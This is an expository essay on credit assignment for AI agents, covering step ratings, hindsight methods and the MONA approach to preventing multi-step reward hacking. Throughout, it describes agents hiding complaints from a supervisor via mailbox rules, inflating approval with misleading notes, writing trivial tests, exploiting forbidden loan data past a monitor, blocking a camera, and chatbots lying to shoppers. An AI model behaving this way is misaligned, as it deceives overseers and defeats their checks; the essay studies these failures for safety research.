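The labellers for *Let's Verify Step by Step* rated about 800,000 steps. A reward model trained on their ratings picked a correct solution for 78.2% of a set of competition problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions to each. A reward model trained on final answers picked a correct solution for 72.4% of the problems, and taking the most common answer was right for 69.6%. The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the gap between them doesn't come only from the kind of label.

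Few developers can afford 800,000 labels for every new task, and labellers would struggle to rate steps whose consequences they can't foresee. Later work therefore mostly derives step ratings from outcomes.

The most direct way to estimate a step's effect is to complete the task many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. Suppose an agent succeeds in 3 of 8 attempts that start before the step and in 5 of 8 that start after it. The estimated advantage of the step is 5/8 − 3/8 = 0.25. Its standard error is about 0.24, so eight attempts from each point can barely distinguish a helpful step from a useless one. The method also takes a lot of computation. In an episode of 50 steps, completing the task eight times from every step takes about 10,000 additional steps.

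The resulting rating measures how much a step helps this particular agent. If the agent reliably notices and repairs a certain mistake, making that mistake will barely lower the step's rating. The method also needs an environment that researchers can reset. They can reload a simulated shop, but if they send a real supplier eight versions of an email, the supplier will remember the earlier ones.

Another method needs less compute because it compares existing attempts that happen to reach the same point. If several attempts at a WebShop task reach the same page and take different actions there, training can compare what followed. Exact matches are rare, so *BLPO* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also pools steps from different tasks. It uses fixed rules to describe how far an agent has got and what its action is for, so picking up an apple in one task can count as the same kind of step as picking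 up a mug in another. It gives less weight to comparisons based on few or inconsistent results. A supervisor with many suppliers could pool replies in a similar way if they assumed that the suppliers were alike in the relevant respects.

### Hindsight from a language model

A language model can assign credit by rereading the episode once the outcome is known, instead of repeating the task. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduced one such method, HCAPO, which scores each action by how probable the model finds it after being told the outcome. But an action may be probable in hindsight only because it was already the obvious choice before the outcome was known. *RELACE* (2026) therefore scores each action with and without knowledge of the outcome and compares the two scores.

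Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBSD*, derive a comparison of this kind from Bayes' rule. They train agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. A good episode should make the correct answer y more probable than it was at the start, when the agent had only the question x. It is hard to calculate that change directly, because it depends on everything the agent might still do. But for an episode τ, Bayes' rule gives

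P(y | x, τ) / P(y | x) = P(τ | x, y) / P(τ | x)

The right-hand side is much easier to estimate. The model calculates how probable the agent's actions were, first with the correct answer in view and then without it. The logarithm of the first probability divided by the second is a sum with one term for each turn. If a search had a probability of 0.2 without the answer and 0.3 with it, its score is log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41.

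Tian and colleagues use the score only to adjust the credit from the final outcome, by at most 10% in either direction. The search above would get 1.1 times the usual credit in a successful episode and 0.9 times the usual penalty in a failed one. With their settings, any score further from zero than about 0.01 reaches the limit, so the method is close to a yes-or-no judgment on each turn. It ignores the roughly 30% of scores nearest to zero, which are mostly noise.

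Even this small adjustment improved accuracy. On 300 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, the agent answered 29.8% correctly before reinforcement learning, 32.3% after GRPO and 35.8% after the new method. On the full benchmark, where the agent could read more text than in training, GRPO lowered accuracy from 44.7% to 40.1%, while the new method raised it to 46.2%. Tian and colleagues blame GRPO's poor credit assignment for the drop. That is plausible, since GRPO improved results on benchmarks that need fewer searches, but letting the agent read more text than in training could also have contributed.

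The method needs a correct answer to show the model, and a model whose probabilities are meaningful. After a supplier gives a discount, a model could estimate whether that result makes the agent's polite opening more probable. The estimate would come from the model's existing assumptions about suppliers, so it could reflect the same prejudices as the supervisor's.

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) instead has the agent diagnose its own errors. After each attempt, the agent reads its record and the outcome, names its errors, and supports each one with an exact quotation from the step where it occurred. A program checks the quotations. The method then compares successful and failed attempts at the same task to estimate how harmful each type of error is, and divides a limited penalty among the steps where the agent identified errors.

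Diagnoses also help when every attempt at a task fails. GRPO gets no training signal from such a group of attempts, because none scores above or below the group's average. In preliminary ALFWorld runs, all attempts had the same outcome in 59% to 64% of groups. With diagnoses, 95% of groups provided a usable signal, compared with 41% under GRPO.

To test whether the penalties hit the right steps, Zhu and colleagues had a separate language model mark the decisive error in each failed attempt. A method would score 1 if that step always got the largest penalty, and 0.5 if it always got the second largest. Diagnosis scored 0.494, a method that compares matching states scored 0.303, and ranking the steps at random scored 0.266. The test measures agreement between two language models, so it can't detect mistakes that both make. But diagnosis also did better on ALFWorld, where a 4-billion-parameter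 agent trained with it completed 91.0% of unseen tasks, against 80.6% with state matching and 71.6% with GRPO, all starting from the same model. On shorter question-answering tasks, diagnosis did slightly worse than both.

The estimated harm from an error is a correlation. Agents that are already off track may search the same drawer repeatedly, which would make repeated searching look like a cause of failure. Looking for the steps that led to success can mislead in a similar way. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a language model to compare a successful attempt with failed ones and pick a short segment for additional credit. The model is instructed not to pick a mistake just because recovering from it later helped.

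### Rubrics for single steps

A rubric lists conditions that a step can meet, so training can rate a step without waiting for the outcome. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed theirs in *TRCA* because there may be hardly any successes to learn from early in training. When they sampled attempts from a small untrained model, 96.5% failed, but human annotators and a language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in the failed attempts gave some useful signal. The standard for usefulness was low, since it included actions that were merely valid commands.

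Before training, a language model writes 15 yes-or-no conditions for each benchmark. Five concern useful information that a step reveals, five concern invalid or pointless actions, and five concern completed parts of the task. Ordinary code then checks every step against them. A step earns a small reward each time it meets a positive condition, and a larger one if no earlier step in the episode has met it. The agent can't collect more of the larger reward by repeating steps, because each condition gives it only once per episode. It could collect more of the smaller reward that way, although the rubric also penalises repeated actions that have no effect.

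Huo and colleagues use an even simpler rubric. In ALFWorld, a response such as "Nothing happens" counts against an action, and confirmation that the agent has picked something up counts in the action's favour. Several bad responses in a row count further against the action. The method multiplies the usual return for the step by a weight based on these signals.

Four of the methods described so far have WebShop results for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of purchases that met every requirement.

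| Source | GRPO | Best other method compared | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Credit Turns Against Tools* | 56.8 | 65.0 | 67.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 56.8 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| Huo and colleagues | 71.4 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 71.4 | 75.5 | 78.4 |

Every new method beats GRPO, which is fairly good evidence that finer credit helps. The ranking among the new methods is much less certain. The two figures for GRPO differ by almost 15 points, which is more than any new method gains over GRPO in the last two rows, so details of the set-up must matter a lot. The 2.5-point lead that Chen and colleagues report is also smaller than the rival method's standard deviation of 4.0 points over three runs.

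A rubric for the email could reward the agent for quoting the right delivery date and the relevant contract clause. It would not cover the supplier's reaction unless the supervisor added a guess about it, which would be forecasting again.

### Whether outcomes are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from ratings of every step. In this sense, step ratings contain nothing that outcomes lack, although the experiments above suggest that they do.

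Jia and colleagues prove a lemma showing that data covering single steps is sufficient even when the supervisor scores only whole episodes. The usual argument for the opposite view is that an outcome belongs to a whole sequence of actions, and no data set could cover every sequence. With two possible actions at each of 50 steps, there are about 10¹⁵ sequences but only 100 combinations of a step and an action. The standard coverage assumption concerns single steps, and requires the data to contain, often enough, the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

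"No harder" allows the number of episodes needed to grow as a power of the number of steps, so the theorem doesn't contradict the earlier calculation, in which 100 steps required 396 episodes. That calculation also wasted information by treating the other 99 steps as noise, even though the agent's choices at those steps are on record. If the final score depends only on those choices, 100 sufficiently varied episodes give 100 equations with 100 unknowns, and solving them gives the exact effect of every step. Jia and colleagues similarly suspect that step supervision has done better in practice because of weak algorithms rather than too little information in the outcomes.

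Their second result is that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal step reward when there is a verifier, or when the agent can repeatedly complete the task from a given point. This supports rating steps by repeated completions, even those of a mediocre agent. It agrees with Marklund and Van Roy's finding that advantages measured against a poor policy still rank all policies correctly.

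A supervisor rating the email can't rely on either assumption. The supplier won't replay the negotiation, and coverage fails for the steps that worry a supervisor most. If an agent has never deleted the only copy of the order records, it has no outcomes to learn from, and collecting some would mean deleting records. Someone has to forecast the consequences of such a step instead.

The outcomes of ordinary emails will come, but slowly. Sending an email returns either 9 or −4.5, with a standard deviation of about 6.6, and on average returns only 1.8 more than holding it. The agent would have to send about 54 emails and collect the replies before that gap was twice the standard error. With one late delivery a week, this would take about a year, whereas a supervisor who already knows similar suppliers could give the agent a useful forecast on the first evening.

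## When later outcomes set the ratings of earlier steps

Waiting for outcomes is slow, and it also gives the agent a reason to influence whatever produces the later ratings. Suppose that, before sending the email, the agent can create a mailbox rule that moves angry replies into an archive folder. If the supplier takes offence, the supervisor never sees the reply and enters 0 instead of −5. Sending the email is then worth

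0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 5.4

instead of 3.6. The supervisor notices only that the agent has changed a setting for no obvious reason, and rates that step −1. Ordinary training adds up the ratings, so creating the rule and then sending the email returns −1 + 0.9 × 5.4 = 3.86. Leaving the mailbox alone, for a rating of 0, and then sending the email returns 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. Training therefore encourages the mailbox rule even though the supervisor marked it down. Only a penalty of more than 1.62 would have reversed this, and the supervisor had no reason to choose one that large.

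Reward hacking means getting a high rating through behaviour the designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step when the high return needs at least two steps together. The mailbox rule alone earns nothing, and the email alone is worth only 3.6. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action gets a high rating directly, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear.

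### How MONA trains a step

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. For an action a in state s, it trains the agent to maximise

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the instantaneous reward for what has happened at the step, and r_A is the supervisor's forecast of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. On the evening of the email, r_I is 0 and r_A is 3.6. Under MONA, the mailbox rule gets −1 and leaving the mailbox alone gets 0, so training discourages the rule regardless of its effect on later ratings.

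The software change is small. Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into single-step episodes, then apply a standard policy-gradient update. Most of the work goes into producing the approval ratings. Nobody has to produce a rating in real time, so a supervisor could ask the agent to explain its action, open a prediction market or commission a research project. But the rating must not draw on what the action actually led to.

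The agent's performance depends on the forecasts. If r_A is the value of continuing with the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If r_A is the value of handing the task to some expert after this step, Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent gets at least as much reward as the expert from every state, because the expert's own choice is always among the actions the agent compares. A supervisor who can accurately predict only the results of their own way of working could therefore train an agent that outperforms a perfect imitation of them.

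Designers can also choose a compromise between MONA and ordinary training, by counting the rewards of a fixed number of steps, M, and leaving the rest to approval:

r_I(now) + γ r_I(one step later) + … + γ^(M−1) r_I(M − 1 steps later) + approval of what follows

M is called the optimisation horizon. Setting M = 1 gives MONA, and setting M to the length of the episode gives ordinary training. A discount factor also reduces the influence of later rewards, but never to zero. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away still has about 35% of its weight, whereas with M = 3 it has none.

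Horizons above 1 are harder to reason about. With M = 2, the reward at the second step helps shape the first action. But the agent's behaviour at the second step depends on the reward at the third, so rewards beyond the horizon indirectly influence the first action too. A longer horizon also doesn't guarantee a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent with a horizon of 1 gets a return of 91 and an agent with a horizon of 2 gets −91, because the path that looks best over two steps ends badly.

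### The incentive theorem

The theorem behind MONA uses a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow runs from each quantity to those it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that quantity, to something that training maximises.

In the email example, one such path leads from creating the mailbox rule to the state of the mailbox, and from there to the supervisor's later rating. Ordinary training counts the later rating, so the agent has an incentive to control the mailbox, and likewise every later state and reward in the episode. MONA leaves later ratings out of what it maximises, so this path no longer creates an incentive. The agent then has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval.

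The current approval is an exception, because the agent still benefits from making the supervisor too optimistic. Suppose the agent attaches a note claiming that this supplier nearly always agrees, and the supervisor raises their estimate of the chance of a good reply from 0.6 to 0.9. The approval for sending the email rises from 13.5 × 0.6 − 4.5 = 3.6 to 13.5 × 0.9 − 4.5 = 7.65.

The theorem also describes what training rewards, not what the agent will do. A language model may already have goals from earlier training and pursue a multi-step hack that MONA never encouraged. Or each step towards a hack may happen to be the one that looks best to the supervisor. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent is much less likely to find a hack by accident than by searching for one, but they offer no guarantee.

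### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. Both methods got the same ratings, but only ordinary training passed later ratings back to earlier steps.

In the coding experiment, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. It wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve the problem. A fixed copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not instructed to consider whether they covered the whole problem. The code's rating was mostly the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. The researchers told the agent to act as a bad programmer because Gemini already solved such problems well and would otherwise have had little to learn.

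After about 500 training steps, the agent under ordinary training was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list of numbers, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later its code returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote more varied tests and called Python's sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training scored higher than MONA on the agents' own tests but lower on better tests that the researchers had held back.

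The weights help explain why ordinary training had this result. The rating for the tests counted a tenth as much as the rating for the code. Tests that scored half a point lower would reduce the agent's total by 0.05, while code that passed one more test in ten would raise it by 0.1.

Part of MONA's success probably came from the rater. On AXRP, Lindner said that the model rating the tests was instructed to judge correctness, but probably also favoured thorough tests a little. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Trivial and thorough tests would then have earned the same rating, so myopic training would not have favoured either, and the agent's tests would have depended on its starting policy. Lindner defended the rater as realistic, since a person would also find ten copies of one test odd. If he is right about the rater, the experiment illustrates how little a supervisor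 may need to contribute under MONA, because a slight preference can be enough when no later reward can outweigh it.

In the loan experiment, the same model summarised a synthetic loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The agent was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any summary that referred to it. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A rewarded decision earned 1 and any other earned −1, so an agent that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

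Over five runs, ordinary training took the agent well above 0.4, although the monitor penalised almost nothing. The MONA agent stayed at about 0.4. To test whether nationality was the cause, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely changed.

The monitor mattered less than the researchers expected. In one run they accidentally gave it the wrong sign, so it rewarded references to nationality, and the results were much the same. They suspect that the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training began. The absence of reported violations is therefore weak evidence that an agent is ignoring forbidden information, even when nobody has trained the agent to evade the monitor.

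The researchers also checked whether the agent was coordinating its two steps. They gave its summaries to an untrained copy of the model and let the copy decide. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the agent, so the hack needed little coordination. The gap then widened, which suggests that the agent had learned to write and read summaries in ways that fitted together.

The third experiment used a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in, so the agent should deliver only one box. But it can first push a box in front of the camera and then deliver both. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode has at most 50, so blocking the camera increases the agent's total reward whenever there is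 time for it.

To set the approval, the researchers calculated how much reward an agent could still get from each position by behaving as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the data they released. Under ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%. Under MONA, it never hacked the reward and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

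An agent might avoid a hack only because it never discovered it. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. This agent unlearned the hack in about as many steps as an agent trained from scratch with MONA needed to learn the task.

### Rough forecasts

The approval in the grid was exact. Supervisors of real agents can't expect that, so Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent failed more often at a horizon of 1, but counting the rewards of a few more steps restored its performance. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which the agent did the task well and left the camera alone.

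They could find that horizon because they knew what the hack looked like and could count how often it occurred. A supervisor who can't recognise the hack would have to guess the horizon. In a version of the grid where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were safe when the hack was more complicated. The supervisor would therefore have to choose a horizon short enough to be safe against the simplest hack the agent might find.

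A further test removed the approval by setting it to 0 everywhere. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than an agent with very noisy approval, so on this grid having no forecasts was safer than having very inaccurate ones. The result doesn't extend to a single 0 among higher ratings, because that 0 still acts as a penalty.

Heath tried a more realistic source of error by training simple classifiers to supply the approval. The classifiers estimate the probabilities that the agent will behave as intended and that it will hack the reward, and the approval is the first minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 steps, or about 31 full-length episodes, compared with about a million steps in the original experiment. Heath acknowledges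 that an agent that usually fails has little chance to hack anything. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and most of its results come from single runs. It's still unclear whether longer training with learned classifiers would produce a useful agent, a hacking one or neither.

### When approval comes from outcomes

Accurate information about outcomes did more damage than random errors in the forecasts. In a second version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues kept the training myopic but had a frozen copy of the model read the summary and make the loan decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to make decisions that depended on nationality.

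The theorem explains why. The agent's summary affects the frozen copy's decision, and that decision now determines the current approval, which MONA still maximises. The agent didn't need to plan its own later steps because another model completed the hack.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe. The table applies each to the email.

| Source of the approval | In the email example | Main drawback |
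|---|---|---|
| Predict how the supervisor would finish the task | "Would this email help me get the discount?" | Rules out steps the supervisor couldn't follow up |
| Predict how useful the action is if the agent continues | "Will the agent probably get the discount from here?" | Rules out steps whose use the supervisor can't see |
| Ask a more powerful predictor | Open a prediction market on the discount | The predictor may foresee a hack and not mention it |
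| Let the supervisor finish the task | Take over the negotiation and see what happens | The agent can steer the supervisor into completing a hack |
| Let the agent finish in a simulator | Negotiate with a simulated supplier | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| Let the agent finish in reality | Wait for the reply and work backwards | Same incentives as ordinary training |

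They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases, and they used it in the main experiments. It requires less of the supervisor than the first, because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have carried out themselves.

A prediction market can be unsafe even though it only makes forecasts. Suppose traders bet on the rating the supervisor will eventually enter for the negotiation. Traders who know about the mailbox rule will expect fewer bad ratings and bid the price up. The supervisor then sees a high forecast and approves of the rule without learning why it works.

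Shah replied to Ngo in 2020 that a supervisor could wait until the end of an episode before giving approval. But the MONA paper, of which Shah is the senior author, puts working backwards from the real outcome last on its list because this turns MONA back into ordinary training. Ngo's worry about manipulation was therefore justified.

Many automatic methods for assigning credit also fall near the bottom of the list, because they complete the task repeatedly or reread an episode after the result is known. This matters less where the agent can't influence how success is measured, as in Go.

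### The case for hindsight

Some of the evidence counts against forecasts. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training on immediate ratings can teach a chatbot to mislead its users, and that showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate largely prevents this.

The main experiment is set in an online shop. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must choose one of three products or buy nothing. Only the chatbot can see the full list of features. The researchers measured what each customer actually gained. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the maximum score is 1.

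A large language model played the customers and rated the chatbot. It gave immediate feedback before learning whether the purchase was suitable, and hindsight feedback after the simulation had revealed this. For one chatbot with 7 billion parameters, immediate feedback led to an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average true score of −0.71. At least 71% of the customers must have bought something unsuitable, since no purchase scores below −1. Hindsight feedback lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised the true score to 0.18.

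Chatbots trained on immediate feedback learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In one example, one told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the three met the 8K requirement.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with the help of chatbots trained in these two ways.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
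|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned whether they had bought the right thing. A supervisor who rated these conversations immediately would have had little reason to prefer the more truthful chatbot.

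The simulated outcomes don't have to be very accurate. When the 7-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes for its own training, the true score was 0.12, only slightly below the 0.18 with a much larger simulator. Liang and colleagues explain that the chatbot can't get higher ratings by exploiting the simulator's mistakes, because they don't depend on what it says. Under immediate feedback, however, the chatbot can get higher ratings by saying things that inflate the customer's expectations.

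The agent's optimistic note to the supervisor works the same way. The supervisor believed the note, which raised the approval for sending the email to 7.65. If the supervisor first saw simulated supplier replies, and the simulator was not given the note, six replies in ten would still be good and the average would stay at 3.6.

### Why both results can hold

Liang and colleagues studied a single-step hack. The chatbot gives its advice, the conversation ends, and the customer later learns a fact about the product. The chatbot can mislead the customer about the television's resolution but can't change the resolution itself. In the loan experiment, a model produced the outcome after reading the agent's summary, so the agent could change the outcome through its wording.

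Rating steps in hindsight therefore reduces the agent's influence over the rater's expectations, but rewards it for influencing whatever produces the outcome. Which danger is greater depends on the task, since the agent would find it hard to alter a supplier's bank transfer but easy to alter the supervisor's mailbox.

A simulated supplier can ignore the agent's note to the supervisor, but it has to read the email, because the simulation is meant to predict how a real supplier would react to it. The agent could therefore learn phrases that get good reactions from the simulator but annoy real suppliers. The simulated shop avoids this problem because its simulator could determine whether a television was suitable without reading the chatbot's advice.

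Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS but still consider forecasts safer for future systems with superhuman abilities, provided other methods deal with single-step hacks. Their argument becomes stronger as agents gain influence over more of what determines an outcome. For a chatbot that can only talk, the shopping experiments are evidence for using hindsight. The email agent is an intermediate case, since it can both mislead the supervisor and rearrange their mailbox.

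### What MONA leaves unsolved

Single-step hacks also appeared in the coding experiment. Even when the tests were good, the agent sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers removed the incentive to do this by penalising long programs. On AXRP, Lindner said that the hack happened more often under ordinary training, but that MONA was not designed to prevent it.

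The protection also depends on what counts as a step. If the supervisor rates the whole negotiation as one step, that step includes both creating the mailbox rule and sending the email, and MONA does nothing to separate them. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to choose steps small enough to evaluate accurately, and well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. They admit that nobody knows how small that would have to be for a very capable agent.

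A supervisor's forecasts can also lead them to reward a long plan. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, illustrated an objection of Ngo's with an agent that writes the first paragraph of a book. The supervisor imagines the finished book, expects it to sell well, and doesn't realise that it will be propaganda for AI. They therefore approve the first step of a plan they would reject if they understood it. The theorem doesn't rule this case out, because the agent hasn't tampered with any later rating.

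Like other methods based on human judgment, MONA keeps an agent from learning good strategies that nobody foresees. It would probably have kept AlphaGo from learning move 37. Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback where they don't trust the outcome measure.

The experiments involve only two steps or a small grid, and the researchers designed all three settings so that a hack was available. A fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, but under both training methods they eventually bid up to their limits, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent. The researchers suspect that their training set-up was at fault.

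In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They recommended better monitoring instead, because they thought developers could probably detect reward hacking and correct it before it caused catastrophic harm. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures of some safety property and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Their assumption about detection and correction looks less secure since July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to the evaluation organisation METR, the agents did this mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

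## Whether saying little gives up control

MONA depends on the supervisor's forecasts, and for many steps a supervisor has none. They may judge two actions equally good, or prefer one so slightly that they rate it only 0.1 higher. One objection is that such a supervisor no longer decides what the agent becomes. The agent has to act at every step, so if the ratings don't determine its action, something else will, such as a habit from pretraining, a rating the supervisor gave in another situation, a second reward in the same training run, or chance.

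The objection gets stronger as the number of steps grows. If the agent has two options at each of 50 steps and the supervisor is indifferent every time, about 10¹⁵ courses of action get the same ratings, and the supervisor might strongly object to some of them. Suppose the agent orders packaging from one of two equally good firms at each step, and the supervisor doesn't care which firm gets any particular order. They may still care if all 50 orders go to one firm and the other closes down, but they never express that preference if they rate each order separately.

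Something similar happened in the loan experiment. The monitor didn't distinguish between summaries that left out nationality, so under ordinary training the reward for the later decision determined which of these the agent wrote, and nationality still influenced the decisions.

### Where indifference leaves the choice

Developers often train language models with a penalty for departing from the starting policy, which is the agent's behaviour before this training. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

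E[r(a)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(a) is the rating of action a, π₀ is the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new policy π departs from π₀, as the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions π takes.

At the best policy, r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) has the same value for every action. If it were higher for one action, the agent could do better by taking that action slightly more often. Solving for π gives

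π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β)

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this formula as an idealised version of reinforcement learning with such a penalty.

Suppose the starting policy holds the email to the supplier 80% of the time and sends it 20% of the time. If the supervisor gives both actions the same rating, whether 0 or 100, the exponential factors cancel and the agent keeps its 80/20 split. The table shows how often the agent sends the email if the supervisor rates sending higher.

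| Lead of sending over holding | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 22% | 20% |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 83% | 25% |

So the objection is correct when the supervisor is indifferent, because the starting policy then determines what the agent does. Whether a preference has only a faint effect depends on β, which the supervisor may not have chosen or even know. A lead of 0.1 barely changes the number of emails when β is 1 but doubles it when β is 0.1. With no penalty, even a tiny lead can eventually determine the agent's choice if the supervisor gives it consistently. The penalty also holds the policy in place when the supervisor is indifferent. Without it, the effects of equal ratings cancel only on average, so sampling noise can gradually move the policy in a direction nobody chose unless the algorithm subtracts the average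 rating.

A supervisor who is truly indifferent loses nothing by leaving a single choice to the starting policy, but one who entered a tie out of ignorance has left the policy a choice that may matter. Leaving the choice to the policy can still be better than guessing, because a pretrained model was trained on a great deal of business correspondence and its choice of supplier may be better informed than the supervisor's. But it may also have a tendency that nobody has examined, such as always writing to the largest supplier first.

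A supervisor can also rate a few steps strongly while saying little about the rest. Deleting the only copy of the order records has an expected value of about −25, and leaving them alone is worth 0. With β = 1, this difference lowers the odds of deletion by a factor of about 70 billion. The supervisor can therefore prevent the deletion without having an opinion about packaging firms. But the formula assumes that training has found the best policy, which requires ratings for the relevant actions. If the agent never tries to delete anything during training and nobody adds the case by hand, the data won't include the −25 rating.

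The formula also treats each step separately, but a real agent's neural network uses the same parameters for every email. A rating in one situation therefore changes behaviour in others, including those where the supervisor left the rating blank. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting policy, extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. If a supervisor praises three emails for their tact and all three are short, the agent may start writing short emails in every situation.

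### Few ratings, small ratings and bad ratings

The objection treats weak supervision as a single thing, but ratings can be sparse, small or poorly informed, and each has a different effect.

Suppose the supervisor rates a random one in 20 emails and gives sending a lead of 3. If training counts the other 19 as 0 but applies the penalty to all 20, the average lead is only 0.15, and with β = 1 the agent sends 23% of its emails. If a reward model instead learns from the rated emails and correctly scores every email, the lead stays at 3 and the agent sends 83%. The supervisor does the same work in both cases, so rating few steps gives up little control as long as the training algorithm can estimate the missing ratings instead of counting them as 0.

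Making poorly informed ratings stronger, however, can do harm. Suppose the starting policy picks the better of two actions 80% of the time, while the supervisor identifies the better one only 60% of the time. With β = 1, a lead of 3 for the supervisor's choice makes the agent pick the better action 99% of the time when the supervisor is right and 17% of the time when they are wrong. Training therefore lowers the agent's overall accuracy from 80% to 66%. A lead of 0.4 would have raised it slightly, to 80.5%. As the lead grows, the agent's accuracy falls towards the supervisor's 60%.

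If the starting policy picks the better action only 20% of the time, a lead of 3 raises that to just over 50%, while a lead of 0.4 raises it only to 22%. Faint ratings leave the starting policy mostly unchanged, including its faults, so they help only when that policy is better than the supervisor's guesses. The supervisor therefore needs some idea of how good the agent already is to choose between strong and faint ratings.

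These figures assume that the supervisor repeats the same guess whenever the same choice comes up. Mistakes that vary from day to day are less of a worry, because training averages the ratings. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and gives a lead of 3, the better action gets an average lead of 0.6, and an agent that started at 80% reaches 88%.

Research on training strong models with labels from weaker ones also finds that a student can outperform its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. For example, if the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student disagrees with the teacher by 0.10 on the same measure, the student's error is at most 0.20. A student that reproduces every label exactly also copies the mistakes and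 gains nothing, so the paper warns against training too long on weak labels. It also concludes that the teacher's accuracy and calibration limit the result, so the teacher needs to know when it is unsure. A poorly informed supervisor might therefore do better to rate only the steps they are sure of.

### Training hard on limited ratings

A developer could respond to the objection by lowering β, so that the supervisor's few opinions count for more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training optimises too strongly against an imperfect set of judgments. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people, and its scores counted as the true quality of a response. The researchers used it to label pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised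 a language model against the smaller models.

True quality first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When the language model wrote many responses and the reward model picked the best, true quality closely followed the curve

R = d(a − b·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, quality peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. The 2024 paper on direct alignment found that the formula also fits methods such as DPO.

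Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't improve the result, but training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. More training on a supervisor's existing judgments therefore can't replace asking for more judgments.

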